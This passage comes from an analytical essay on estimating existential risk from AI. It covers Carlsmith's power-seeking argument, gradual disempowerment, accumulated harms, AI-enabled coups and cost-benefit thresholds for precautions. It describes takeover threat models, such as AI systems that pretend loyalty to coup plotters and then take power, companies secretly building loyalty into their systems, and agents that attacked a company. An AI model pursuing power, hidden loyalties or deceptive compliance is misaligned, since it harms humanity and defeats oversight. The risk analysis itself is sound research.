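Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, argues that a list of survival stories gives an upper bound on the risk because it is bound to miss some ways of surviving, while a list of premises gives a lower bound because it misses some ways catastrophe could happen. He recommends using both. As an example of a missing survival story, he suggests that well-behaved AI systems might hold dangerous ones in check. Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a fifth story but doubt that they have missed much else. Someone estimating whether a friend will come to a party can list most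 of the likely reasons for not coming, because people have been to a great many parties, but nobody has seen a civilisation deal with extremely powerful AI.

The two bounds also need to be about the same event. Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand years, and they do not count a world in which AI systems govern but leave people considerable personal freedom. Carlsmith considers only the period up to 2070, and he would probably count such a world as a catastrophe if people had not chosen it.

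### The same beliefs written both ways

A reader with consistent beliefs gets the same total from either method. Suppose she sorts 1,000 equally likely futures by the four survival stories. The probabilities below are invented, and each is conditional on the earlier safeguards having failed.

| Stage | Worded as catastrophe | Worded as survival | Futures that end safely here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Extremely powerful AI is possible: 80% | Scientific barriers prevent it: 20% | 200 |
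| Cultural plateau | Humanity does not ban it: 90% | Humanity bans it: 10% | 80 |
| Alignment | Its goals threaten humanity: 40% | Its goals keep humanity safe: 60% | 432 |
| Oversight | People fail to stop it: 25% | People detect and disable it: 75% | 216 |

In the catastrophe wording, she multiplies 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.25 to get 0.072, or 7.2%. In the survival wording, she adds up the futures that end safely, which total 928 out of 1,000, leaving 72. She cannot add the survival percentages themselves, which total 165%, because each applies only to the futures that reach that stage.

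The wording may still change her answers. In the catastrophe version, 90% looks overconfident, so she might put 80% for the absence of a ban and 75% for the possibility of extremely powerful AI. If she left the rest alone, her total risk of catastrophe would be 6%. In the survival version, she has to believe in particular rescues that each look speculative, so she might give them 15%, 5%, 50% and 60%, which makes the total risk 16%. Each answer is within fifteen points of what she believes, but the second total is well over twice the first.

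How much this happens in practice is uncertain. When Carlsmith rewrote his six premises as claims that things would go well, his probabilities were exact complements of the originals, and his chance of avoiding catastrophe came out at about 95%. But he had deliberately made the numbers consistent, and he admits he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises, so his experience is weak evidence about how someone new to the argument would answer.

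Padding the list lowers the estimated risk in both forms of the argument. A sceptic can add premises that a catastrophe needs, and an optimist can add stories in which humanity survives. Each addition multiplies the risk by another number below one. If a new item only describes part of something already on the list, the reader has to raise the other probabilities to compensate, which is easy to forget.

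### Checks before trusting the product

Merging premises is a quick way to test whether estimates are consistent, because a shorter argument that requires less should never come out less likely. Carlsmith gives his three merged premises 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to about 4.6%. His six premises multiply to about 5.1%, even though the longer version also requires strong incentives. His figures for the longer version imply at least 23% for the last merged premise, rather than 20%. This mismatch is negligible compared with his other uncertainty, since his low and high estimates for the premises give totals from about 1% to 40%. The same test might reveal a fivefold mismatch in another reader's estimates.

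She should also work out the probability she is giving to the opposite of each premise and see whether she would defend it. The superforecasters' 5% for Disempowerment means a 95% chance that humanity keeps control after power-seeking AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. Anyone who would hesitate to defend the 95% should not be comfortable with the 5%. This check works equally well for overconfidence about safety and about doom.

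It helps to state the running product as a forecast. Multiplying the panel's first four figures gives about a 10% chance that by 2070 people will have built and deployed systems whose power-seeking causes a trillion dollars of damage. If that seems far too high or too low to a forecaster, she must think at least one of the four figures is wrong, and she can find out which before reaching the premises that are hardest to imagine. For those, she can suppose that such damage has just been reported and write down what she would then believe, including how strongly she would think AI systems seek power.

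Finally, she should estimate the probability of the conclusion directly before she multiplies the premises, so that the product does not influence her. Kokotajlo's premise probabilities multiply to about 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. When the two disagree, averaging them would hide the reason. She needs to decide whether her direct estimate includes routes outside the argument or whether she has set a conditional probability too low. If it includes other routes, she should list them and give them their own probabilities. If a conditional probability is too low, it is most likely the one for High-Impact Failures or Disempowerment.

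## Adding routes to catastrophe that need no tendency to seek power

Carlsmith calls any estimate based on his six premises a lower bound, even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI before 2070. Somebody might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive to do so, or a system too limited to count as an APS system might seek power. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases, all of which still involve AI systems that seek power. His figure leaves out cases where AI gives power to the wrong people and cases where flawed objectives lead to catastrophe without any power-seeking.

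Estimating the total risk from AI requires separate estimates for these other routes. For each one, the questions are whether it could happen without instrumental convergence and whether the result would be as bad and as permanent as an existential catastrophe.

### Institutions that stop depending on people

In 2025 Kulveit and colleagues described a scenario they called gradual disempowerment, in which people lose control of society without anybody seizing it. According to the summary in *Why do we need social singularity* (Jedlička, 2026), AI systems become better than human experts in many fields at once. They replace workers and then the people who make economic decisions. AI-generated content reshapes culture, and governments come to rely on an AI bureaucracy that is effective but leaves no room for democratic participation.

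These changes reinforce each other because governments and companies serve people partly out of need. A government that collects its taxes from automated firms and polices its cities with robots loses little when its citizens go on strike. The citizens then have less power to object to the next change.

*Who's in Charge* (2026), which examines how people use language models, suggests that before people have to compete with independent AI agents, they will probably compete with people who work alongside AI. If those people let the AI's judgements replace their own and still outperform everyone who works without it, more and more important work will reflect values that few people hold.

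In this scenario, power is useful to companies and governments even if no AI system seeks it. A company that puts a human manager in charge of every decision may lose its customers to one that doesn't. Even if no manager cared about growth for its own sake, the companies that grew would be the ones left in the market. An AI system that faithfully serves a company also helps it achieve its goals, which may differ from what its workers, customers or neighbours want. Showing that AI systems won't seek power therefore doesn't rule out institutions using them to gain it.

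The researcher Tom Davidson explains his scepticism in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*. He accepts that people may stop earning wages, but argues that they would still own capital, which AI could invest for them, and that governments could tax AI systems' earnings. He expects this to concentrate wealth, which is different from everybody losing power. He also says the few dozen people who run the leading countries and AI companies would have truthful, superintelligent advisers to warn them, and strong reasons to cooperate. He thinks everybody could still lose power after people had learned to align AI, but guesses that this is ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

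The interviewer Rob Wiblin raised a similar point about ownership with David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors. Duvenaud believes that ordinary competition would produce a race to the bottom even if each person's AI served that person perfectly. Part of this disagreement is about the word "aligned". People could lose control of the institutions that use aligned systems if "aligned" means doing what the developer wants, but not if it means protecting humanity's long-term interests. The rest is about how hard a small group of leaders would find it to stop competing, and Davidson has the stronger argument on that point as long as the group stays small.

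Davidson also constructs the most convincing version he can. In it, about twenty leading AI companies are spread across several rival blocs, and businesses profit from slightly misaligned systems that don't seek power. People come to accept that these systems spend resources on worthless projects of their own. Those who disagree use less AI, so their share of the world's wealth shrinks. Davidson doubts that such mild misalignment would last, because millions of AI systems would spend years working on the problem. They would solve it if they were well enough aligned, and if they were sabotaging the work, the danger would be the familiar one of AI systems that seek power.

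The objection about permanence is harder to answer. Jedlička complains that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out meaningful opposition. People who lose their jobs and their votes usually organise, and the process would be slow enough for them to see it happening. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026), people who survive are permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and will never again have a realistic way to restore it. They can have influence without supervising every decision, so humanity would not be disempowered in this sense if AI systems ran the power stations and drafted the laws but voters could still change course. Thorstad reports a similar argument from Bales that many forms of disempowerment could fall well short of existential catastrophe.

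In discussing the sixth premise, Carlsmith says he thinks sharing power with AI systems may eventually be the right path for humanity, provided people choose it deliberately and understand what they are doing. But in a gradual disempowerment, people might choose every step without ever choosing the result. How bad that would be depends on whether choosing the steps counts as consenting to the result.

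### Harms that add up, and deliberate attacks

In gradual disempowerment, institutions may keep working smoothly after they stop serving people. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, instead considers institutions that break down. On her "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society until another shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

She illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated media have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then a cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. The blackouts cause a financial crash, which leads to riots. People no longer trust official information, so governments struggle to restore order, while errors in the AI systems that run hospitals and communications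 make things worse. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and no country can coordinate a response.

Kasirzadeh contrasts this with the "decisive" route, in which one superintelligent system seeks resources and survival as means to its goal. Her story needs no such system, and the AI systems in it can be ordinary and each do limited harm. The people in it do seek power, though. Somebody plans the cyberattack, some countries go to war out of opportunism, and governments meet resistance to surveillance with more surveillance.

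She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, so a failure in one place can quickly spread everywhere, as Covid-19 did. This explains why a collapse might be global, but not why the survivors could never rebuild. Economies recovered from Covid-19 within a few years. Her hypothesis includes the word "unrecoverable", so anyone who assigns it a probability needs a separate reason to expect that recovery would be impossible. The case is stronger for what she calls a weaker interpretation, in which accumulated harms are catastrophic but not existential.

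Her story includes bioterrorism, in which people with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. This route depends least on instrumental convergence. The AI system supplies knowledge for the attacker's goal, so it could be perfectly obedient and have no plans of its own. The attacker may want power, like a government that threatens its rivals with a new disease, or may only want to kill people.

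Scale is again the difficulty. An attack that killed half of humanity would be the worst disaster in history, but about four billion people would survive and might recover. Such an attack could still make other routes more likely, for example if frightened governments gave one leader emergency powers or rushed untested AI systems into use.

### Obedient AI in the hands of a few people

Dictators have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers, who might refuse orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this dependence, allowing a very small group or even one person to seize power in a country, including an established democracy.

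"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems loyal only to him. The leader of an AI company could secretly make its systems loyal to herself and have each generation build the same loyalty into the next, until some of them controlled military robots. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to design weapons, plan strategy or hack into an army's equipment. The plotters might not need to control a whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening.

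Solving alignment would not remove the danger of misuse, because the AI systems would still be doing what somebody wanted. *Misalignment or misuse* (2025) presents this as a dilemma. A misaligned general AI system might take power for itself, while an aligned one would give the people who controlled it more power than anyone has ever had, and plausibly nobody could be trusted with that much.

Instrumental convergence still matters for this route, but in the human plotters. Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many leaders would try to seize power. They think the most plausible plotter would start by seeking much more moderate power, and would value it as a means, perhaps to promote an ideology or to prevent a catastrophe they believe would follow if somebody else took control. This route depends on the few people who run AI companies, governments and armies, and Carlsmith's comparison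 of gains and losses applies to them too. An official who would never join a coup with a 5% chance of success might join one with a 90% chance.

The best reason to doubt that a coup would be an existential catastrophe is that it might affect only one country, and might not last. Davidson and colleagues reply that the coup's leaders could stay in power indefinitely by building AI systems that preserved their goals. They acknowledge that other countries could prevent this unless the leaders came to dominate the world, but they think rapid AI progress might let the country that is ahead in AI do so. They also think that countermeasures, such as independent audits for hidden loyalties, could make the risk very low if work on them started immediately.

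An estimate for this route therefore needs at least two probabilities. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup in a leading country by 2070, and a 20% chance that such a coup would lead to permanent rule over practically everybody. If she also thinks such rule would be bad enough to count as an existential catastrophe, her estimate for this route is 2%. An estimate of 10% would wrongly include coups that other countries contain or that end when the leader dies.

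### Systems told to seek power, or rewarded for having it

Bales and colleagues mention in a footnote that people might deliberately give AI systems the goal of gaining power, in which case the problem would not depend on instrumental convergence. For example, a system might try to take control of a rival's computer networks because a general ordered it to.

But this route adds less to the total than it seems to. If the system does only what the general intended, it is a weapon, and any catastrophe should be counted under coups or misuse. If it goes on to take control of the general's own networks, it is seeking power in a way its designers did not intend. That fits Carlsmith's definition, so the six premises may already cover it.

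A system could also come to value power for its own sake because training rewarded gaining power. Bales and colleagues describe an agent that learned to collect apples in a virtual world while avoiding monsters. It learned to collect shields for protection, but kept collecting them in places with no monsters, where this wasted effort. Similarly, a system might be trained in business simulations where the firms that bought up their rivals usually earned the most. It might learn to want acquisitions whether or not they earned anything.

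Training rewards seeking power in this story only if power is useful at some point, as shields were for the agent that collected them. But the trained system need not work out that power would serve some further goal, and it may keep seeking power after power stops being useful. Thorstad's objection that agents often decline to pursue useful things therefore has less force here. His doubts about degree still apply, because wanting to acquire things is very different from wanting to rule humanity. Developers could also penalise the habit if they noticed it.

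Unintended power-seeking of this kind meets Carlsmith's definition whatever caused it. It is another reason to believe Alignment Difficulty and the premises that follow, not a separate risk to add to the total. A reader who rejects instrumental convergence should therefore not automatically set the product of the six premises' probabilities to zero. If she attributed one of Carlsmith's five percentage points to systems that valued power for itself, that point would remain.

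### From separate routes to a total

Suppose a forecaster gives 5% to Carlsmith's argument, 2% to a permanent AI-enabled coup, and 2% to gradual disempowerment, accumulated harms and misuse taken together. The figures are invented, apart from the 5%. If the three routes are independent, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 8.8%

This is slightly less than the 9% she would get by adding the three figures, because adding them would count some futures twice. If she becomes convinced that AI systems will not seek power at all and sets the 5% to zero, the total is 1 − 0.98 × 0.98, or about 4%.

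The routes are unlikely to be independent. Careless competition between AI companies, for example, would make all three more likely, so they would tend to occur in the same futures. But the total can only range from 5%, if the two smaller routes occur only in futures where the first does too, to 9%, if no two ever occur in the same future.

Double counting is a more serious problem when a single story fits two routes. Davidson and colleagues describe a coup in which the plotters use AI systems that only pretend to be loyal, and the systems take power from the plotters once the coup succeeds. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, an online version of the report, thinks a coup attempt would make this second takeover easy, because the plotters would have to rely on AI systems to seize power for them and could not easily use people to control those systems at the same time.

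The forecaster can avoid counting this story twice by sorting futures by who ends up in control. Suppose half of her 2% for coups consists of cases where the AI systems take over from the plotters, and her 5% already included them. Suppose also, to keep the arithmetic simple, that each future has only one ending.

| How it ends | If AI systems may seek power | If they never do |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems take control directly | 4% | 0% |
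| AI systems take control from the leaders of a coup | 1% | 0% |
| The leaders of a coup keep control | 1% | 2% |
| Gradual disempowerment, accumulated harms or misuse | 2% | 2% |
| Total | 8% | 4% |

Without power-seeking AI, the total falls by four points rather than five, because the plotters in the second row would no longer lose control to their own systems. They would stay in power and move to the third row.

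Her reason for dropping the first route can also change the risk from the others. Suppose she thinks alignment is equally likely to succeed or fail. If it fails, there is a 10% chance that AI systems take over and no chance of a lasting coup, because the plotters could not control their systems. If it succeeds, there is no chance of AI takeover but a 4% chance of a lasting coup. These figures average to the same 5% and 2%. If she then learns that alignment will succeed, she should lower her estimate for AI takeover to zero and raise her estimate for a lasting coup from 2% to 4%. Adding the remaining 2% brings her total to about 6%, not 4%.

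An objection to instrumental convergence therefore does not show that AI is safe, because much of the risk remains, but it also provides no evidence that the remaining figures are right. The 2% for coups depends on what ambitious people would do with obedient systems and whether anybody could stop them. Somebody who thought the chance of a coup was one in a thousand would be left with about 2% in total. A defender of Carlsmith's argument who loses the debate about power-seeking cannot cite the remaining risk as proof that she was right to worry about takeover by AI systems.

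Keeping the routes separate also matters for policy, because a measure that reduces one risk may increase another. Kasirzadeh suggests centralised control for the decisive route, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, and a network of separate monitoring bodies for accumulating harms. Davidson and colleagues want governments to avoid centralising AI development in one project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks, because whoever ran it would be well placed to stage a coup. A government that expects AI systems to seek power has a stronger case for such a project than one that mainly worries about the people who would run it.

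## Recalculating the risk under weaker readings and judging whether it is enough

The probabilities Carlsmith assigned to his premises in 2021 multiply to 5.1%. A reader who thinks AI systems will seek power less often than he assumed, or will not go as far in seeking it, can replace some of his probabilities and multiply again. If she lists the old probabilities beside the new ones, others can see which changes produced her answer.

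### Lowering one premise or three

Suppose she accepts that companies will struggle to build systems that don't seek power, but doubts High-Impact Failures because she expects engineers to stop most attempts before they do much damage. Lowering that premise's probability from 65% to 25%, the superforecaster panel's figure, reduces the total risk to 2.0%. Lowering it to 10% reduces the total to 0.8%.

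She can leave the other probabilities unchanged only if her reason has no bearing on those premises. If she thinks the tendency to seek power is weaker than Carlsmith supposed, she should lower her probabilities for Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment too. Suppose she gives 20% to Alignment Difficulty, 25% to High-Impact Failures and 20% to Disempowerment. The total falls to 0.5%, about a tenth of Carlsmith's, although she has divided no single figure by more than 2.6.

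She chose those three figures by intuition. A more careful method is to return to the earlier example of a reader who thought a strong tendency and a weak one equally likely. If that reader now thinks a strong tendency is only 20% likely, the same calculation gives 28% for Alignment Difficulty, 46% for High-Impact Failures and 33% for Disempowerment, for a total risk of 2.1%. Disempowerment falls least because the damage it assumes would be evidence of a strong tendency.

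In this example the total falls almost in proportion to the probability of a strong tendency. It is 0.6% if that probability is 5%, and less than 0.1% if she is certain that the tendency is weak. Two people who both call themselves doubtful about power-seeking can therefore reach very different totals. Someone who sees a one in five chance of a strong tendency has a total more than twenty times as high as someone who is certain that it is weak.

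### When the early premises stop being doubtful

A reader in 2026 has reasons to raise Carlsmith's figure for Timelines. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July made plans and carried them out together. Companies were already building such agents and selling access to some of them, which is most of what Incentives requires. This doesn't settle either premise. Breaking into one company doesn't show that a system outperforms the best human hackers, and agents that were trying to pass a test gave little sign of understanding what power over people would do for them. But developers have more than forty years before 2070 to close these gaps.

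Suppose she gives both premises 95%. With Carlsmith's other figures unchanged, the total rises from 5.1% to 8.9%. In the original argument, the first two premises cut the total roughly in half, and the three premises that depend on power-seeking divide it by almost ten. At 95% each, the first two reduce it by only about a tenth, so anyone who still argues for a low total has to assign low probabilities to Alignment Difficulty, High-Impact Failures or Disempowerment.

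Forecasters who disagree about the danger had largely reached this position by 2023. In April and May of that year, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 AI experts who were worried about it. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%, and the median worried participant put it at 20%. Yet the sceptics put the chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 at 90%, and the worried group put it at 88%.

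Their deadline is thirty years later than Carlsmith's, so these figures can't replace a Timelines estimate. The two groups also disagreed about how long AI would take to go far beyond human abilities. But much of the rest of their dispute concerned questions that belong to the power-seeking premises: how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to human extinction, whether killing everybody would still be difficult for an advanced system, and how well society would respond.

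Theoretical arguments mostly did not persuade the sceptics, who said that real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would change their minds. They made their forecasts three years before the incidents of 2026, so some may have changed their views since, though probably not by much. The Institute looked for questions that would be settled by 2030, and it expected the answer to one of the best to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

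The 8.9% may be too low for someone who expects APS systems by 2030, because it comes from raising Timelines and leaving everything else alone. Carlsmith's 40% for Alignment Difficulty makes some allowance for the progress that could be made in fifty years. She can't count on that time, and she should also allow for the extra decades in which something could go wrong before 2070.

The table collects these results, with the probability of the catastrophe premise held at 95% throughout. The last column spreads each total evenly over the 44 years from 2026 to 2070, which is crude but makes the totals comparable with estimates that cover a single decade.

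| Version | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment Difficulty | High-Impact Failures | Disempowerment | Total by 2070 | Per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 5.1% | 1.17% |
| Failures less likely | 65% | 80% | 40% | 25% | 40% | 2.0% | 0.45% |
| Failures much less likely | 65% | 80% | 40% | 10% | 40% | 0.8% | 0.18% |
| One in five chance of a strong tendency | 65% | 80% | 28% | 46% | 33% | 2.1% | 0.48% |
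| Weaker tendency in all three | 65% | 80% | 20% | 25% | 20% | 0.5% | 0.11% |
| Early premises nearly settled | 95% | 95% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 8.9% | 2.03% |
| Early premises nearly settled, failures less likely | 95% | 95% | 40% | 25% | 40% | 3.4% | 0.78% |
| Early premises nearly settled, weaker tendency in all three | 95% | 95% | 20% | 25% | 20% | 0.9% | 0.19% |

A reasonable person could change the probabilities of some premises more than others. Making Incentives certain would raise Carlsmith's total only to 6.4%, and making Catastrophe certain would raise it only to 5.4%. Making either Disempowerment or Alignment Difficulty certain would raise it to 12.8%. The probability of Disempowerment could also be much lower, because careful people disagree about it so much. Changing that figure alone from Lifland's 80% to the superforecasters' 5% lowers the total from 10.3% to 0.6%. Disempowerment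 matters more than any other single premise. The strength of the tendency to seek power is not a separate premise, but it matters even more because it affects Disempowerment and two other premises.

### The probability at which a precaution pays

High stakes do not make a catastrophe more likely. A house is no more likely to burn down because a valuable painting hangs in the hall, but its owner has a better reason to buy a good alarm. If a precaution costs C and removes a fraction f of the risk p of a loss L, it pays when p × f × L is greater than C, or:

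p > C / (f × L)

Suppose an alarm costs £200 and would prevent half the losses from a fire. If the contents of the house are worth £10,000, the alarm is worth buying when the chance of a fire is above 4%. If a painting brings their value to £1 million, the alarm is worth buying when the chance is above 0.04%.

Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, gives figures for doing the same with global catastrophes, which it defines as events that kill at least five billion people. In such an event, each of 330 million Americans would have at least a five in nine chance of dying. American government departments value a saved life at $7 million or more. Multiplying these gives a loss of about $1.3 quadrillion. Shulman and Thornley discount future benefits by 7% a year, the highest rate the government uses, which halves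 the loss to about $650 trillion for a catastrophe ten years away.

They propose a programme against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. It would be worth its cost if it lowered the risk of a global catastrophe by about 0.06 percentage points. They expect a reduction of at least 0.1 points and think 0.5 more likely, though they support this mainly by asking readers to agree that it sounds plausible. They allot up to $10 billion of the total to AI safety and governance. That part alone would be worth its cost if it lowered the risk by 0.0015 percentage points, or about one chance in 65,000.

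How large the risk from power-seeking AI must be to justify spending $10 billion depends on how much of the risk the money would remove. If it would remove a hundredth, the spending is worthwhile when the risk is above about 0.15% in the decade. Every row of the table meets that threshold except the one with Carlsmith's early premises and a weaker tendency in all three, where the risk is 0.11%. That row also passes if the money would remove a fiftieth of the risk. So for a precaution this cheap, the strength of the power-seeking claim matters less than whether the precaution works.

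The calculation counts the loss of human control as five billion deaths. Someone who expects AI systems to take power but leave most people alive and comfortable should use a smaller figure, and will need a higher probability to reach the same expected loss.

Very expensive precautions are harder to justify. The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that the United States gave up about 4% of a year's income during the Covid-19 pandemic, in response to a mortality rate of about 0.3%. He assumes that an average American's remaining life is worth about 120 years of income, that spending can remove at most half of the risk from AI, and that spending a whole year's national income would remove a quarter of it. On these assumptions, spending that much is worthwhile if p × 1/4 × 120 is greater than 1, where p is the risk in the decade,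 so p must be above 3.3%. No row of the table has a decade risk close to that, not even the one with a total of 8.9%.

Jones himself reaches a much lower threshold. He finds that optimal spending is 15.8% of national income every year for ten years if the risk is 1%, 8.3% if it is 0.5%, and nothing if it is 0.1%. His approximate formula puts the break-even risk at about 0.3%. These results are hard to reconcile with his own valuation of life. If the risk is 1% and money can remove half of it, then at $10 million a life the removable part is worth $50,000 a person. Over ten years that is $5,000 a year, or 6% of average income, so nobody should pay 15.8% a year even to remove the whole removable part. His model seems to include ten years of spending in the risk reduction but only one year in the cost.

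Jones also tries giving weight to as many future people as are alive now, which triples the value at stake. The threshold then falls from 3.3% to 1.1%, and Carlsmith's original estimate of 1.17% a decade just exceeds it. Giving weight to many more future people could make the threshold arbitrarily low.

### Whether high stakes can make a low probability sufficient

Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could damage its seals. NASA's managers had aimed for a one in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure at each launch, but engineers surveyed afterwards put the chance nearer one in 100. For AI, Price suggests that the accident rate of commercial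 aviation, about one serious accident in ten million flights, is a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk.

By that standard even 0.5% is 50,000 times too high, and there would be no point in arguing over whether the right figure is 5% or 0.5%. But the standard doesn't account for what we would lose by meeting it. Airlines can reach one in ten million and still fly. Nobody knows how to develop advanced AI at that level of risk, so applying the limit strictly would mean not developing it and losing whatever medicines or wealth it might have brought. Price's principle is more convincing as a rule about which dangers deserve investigation, which is how he mostly uses it.

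Thorstad notes that worries about existential risk from AI have already led to an international summit, a sweeping bill in the California legislature, and a donation of over $600 million to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on such risks. He writes that concern on this scale should rest on a "correspondingly strong argument", and he doesn't think the argument from power-seeking is strong enough.

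Price replies to people like Thorstad that the burden of proof is unequal. He thinks those who want to set the danger aside have to meet a much higher standard than those who raise it, because dismissing a real danger would be so harmful. He borrows a comparison from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency room doctors investigate many patients who turn out not to have had heart attacks, because missing one could be fatal. Criminal courts let some guilty people go, because convicting the innocent is so bad.

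Douglas's comparison supports Thorstad as much as Price, because the right standard depends on how bad a mistake would be in each direction. Funding safety research, or requiring companies to report incidents, is like giving a patient with chest pain a quick test. If AI systems turn out to have no interest in power, little is lost. A worldwide ban on advanced AI would be more like a criminal conviction. It would be expensive and hard to reverse, and could deprive people of a great deal, so its supporters need a strong argument of the kind Thorstad asks for. The break-even formula also requires a larger p when C is larger.

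Thorstad also points out that a precaution can pass the break-even test without being the best use of the money, which the formula doesn't take into account. He notes that doubts about AI risk make work on poverty, global health or climate change relatively more attractive. Suppose another programme could save lives for $1 million each, a seventh of the value that Shulman and Thornley use. Spending on AI safety would then have to lower the risk by more than seven times the break-even amount to be the better choice. Several rows that pass the first test would fail this one unless the money removed well over a hundredth of the risk.

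There is also a worry about acting on very small probabilities at all. Philosophers call it Pascal's mugging, after an imagined unarmed mugger who persuades his victim to hand over his wallet by promising an astronomically large reward. However unlikely the promise is, the mugger can always name a reward big enough to make up for it. An argument that multiplies a tiny chance of catastrophe by trillions of future lives has the same form. Shulman and Thornley complain that one prominent argument for protecting future generations "overshoots" in this way. If it would be an overwhelming loss for future generations never to exist, governments should accept extreme costs for minuscule reductions in risk, and might, for example, cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies. The two think no democracy would put up with this, and they recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis,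 which counts mainly what present people would pay for their own safety.

Price replies that the objection is beside the point, because the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". This is true of Carlsmith's estimate and mostly true of the weaker versions. The lowest row of the table comes to 0.11% a decade. About 41,000 Americans die on the roads each year, so an American's chance of dying that way in a decade is about 0.12%, and wearing a seat belt to reduce that risk is not giving in to a Pascal's mugging. Price's reply does not help someone whose total is one in five million, as Thorstad's was when he reviewed Carlsmith's report. A defender who tells him that the stakes make up for the difference is using the same argument as the mugger.

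### When a flaw in the argument outweighs its result

A defender has a better answer to extremely low estimates. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Where X is the catastrophe and A is the claim that the argument is sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it does, then the chance that the report is flawed and the disaster happens is one in a million. This is a thousand times the report's figure and makes up almost all of the total risk.

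Flaws this serious are not rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred scientific papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They look for mistakes in the background theory, the model that applies it to the case, and the arithmetic. An estimate of AI risk could contain any of these mistakes. The theory of how planning systems behave might be false, the six premises might misdescribe how events would unfold, or someone might multiply medians that shouldn't be combined.

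The same point has come up in law. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) discusses how much weight to give very low estimates of the danger from advanced experiments. One speaker at a conference on catastrophic risks mentioned probabilities below one in 10^40. The chance that such an estimate is wrong is far greater than the estimate itself.

If Thorstad allowed a one in twenty chance that his reasoning contained a serious flaw, and thought the risk would be 1% if it did, his total would rise from one in five million to about one in 2,000, or 0.05%. The same allowance makes little difference to larger estimates. Carlsmith's 5.1% becomes 4.9%, and the reader with 0.5% stays at about 0.5%. On these assumptions, when the calculated risk is far below 0.05%, the total depends mostly on the chance that the calculation is flawed and the risk if it is.

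This gives the sceptic a minimum estimate, but little follows from it. The 1% is a guess, and Ord and colleagues acknowledge that the probability of a disaster if the argument fails is usually very hard to estimate. A total risk of 0.05% by 2070 would also justify spending $10 billion only if the money removed more than an eighth of that risk. Allowing for a flawed argument lowers extremely high estimates as well as raising extremely low ones. Someone who is 98% sure of catastrophe, but allows a one in ten chance that her argument is flawed, in which case she would put the risk at 20%, should report about 90%.

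### What a reported estimate should state

A bare figure such as "5%" is of little use to someone deciding what to do. Anyone who reports one should name the event, the date by which it would happen and the routes it covers. Carlsmith's total, for example, leaves out the risk from coups, misuse and institutions that stop depending on people. The report should also give a probability for each premise and for a strong tendency to seek power. Carlsmith gave no such breakdown for his later figure of more than 10%, so readers can't tell which premises he had come to think more likely.

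She should also say how stable the figure is. Carlsmith admits that his central estimate moves between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he has been thinking about. He also gives two reasons to doubt his whole approach. Very specific pictures of the future usually turn out to be wrong, and most of the people he discusses the subject with are friends and colleagues who were already worried about it. Readers can't correct for influences like these unless the forecaster mentions them.

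Finally, she should say what decision the figure is meant to support, and what probability that decision needs. She might write, "I give about 2% to an existential catastrophe from unintended power-seeking by AI systems before 2070, and my answer has ranged from 0.5% to 5% over the past year. I think there is a one in five chance that such systems will be strongly inclined to seek power, and my figures for the six premises are 65%, 80%, 28%, 46%, 33% and 95%. If my reasoning has a serious flaw, which I think is about 10% likely, I would guess 3%. I think this risk is enough to justify $10 billion of safety research, if the research would remove at least a hundredth of the risk, but too little to justify giving up a year's national income."
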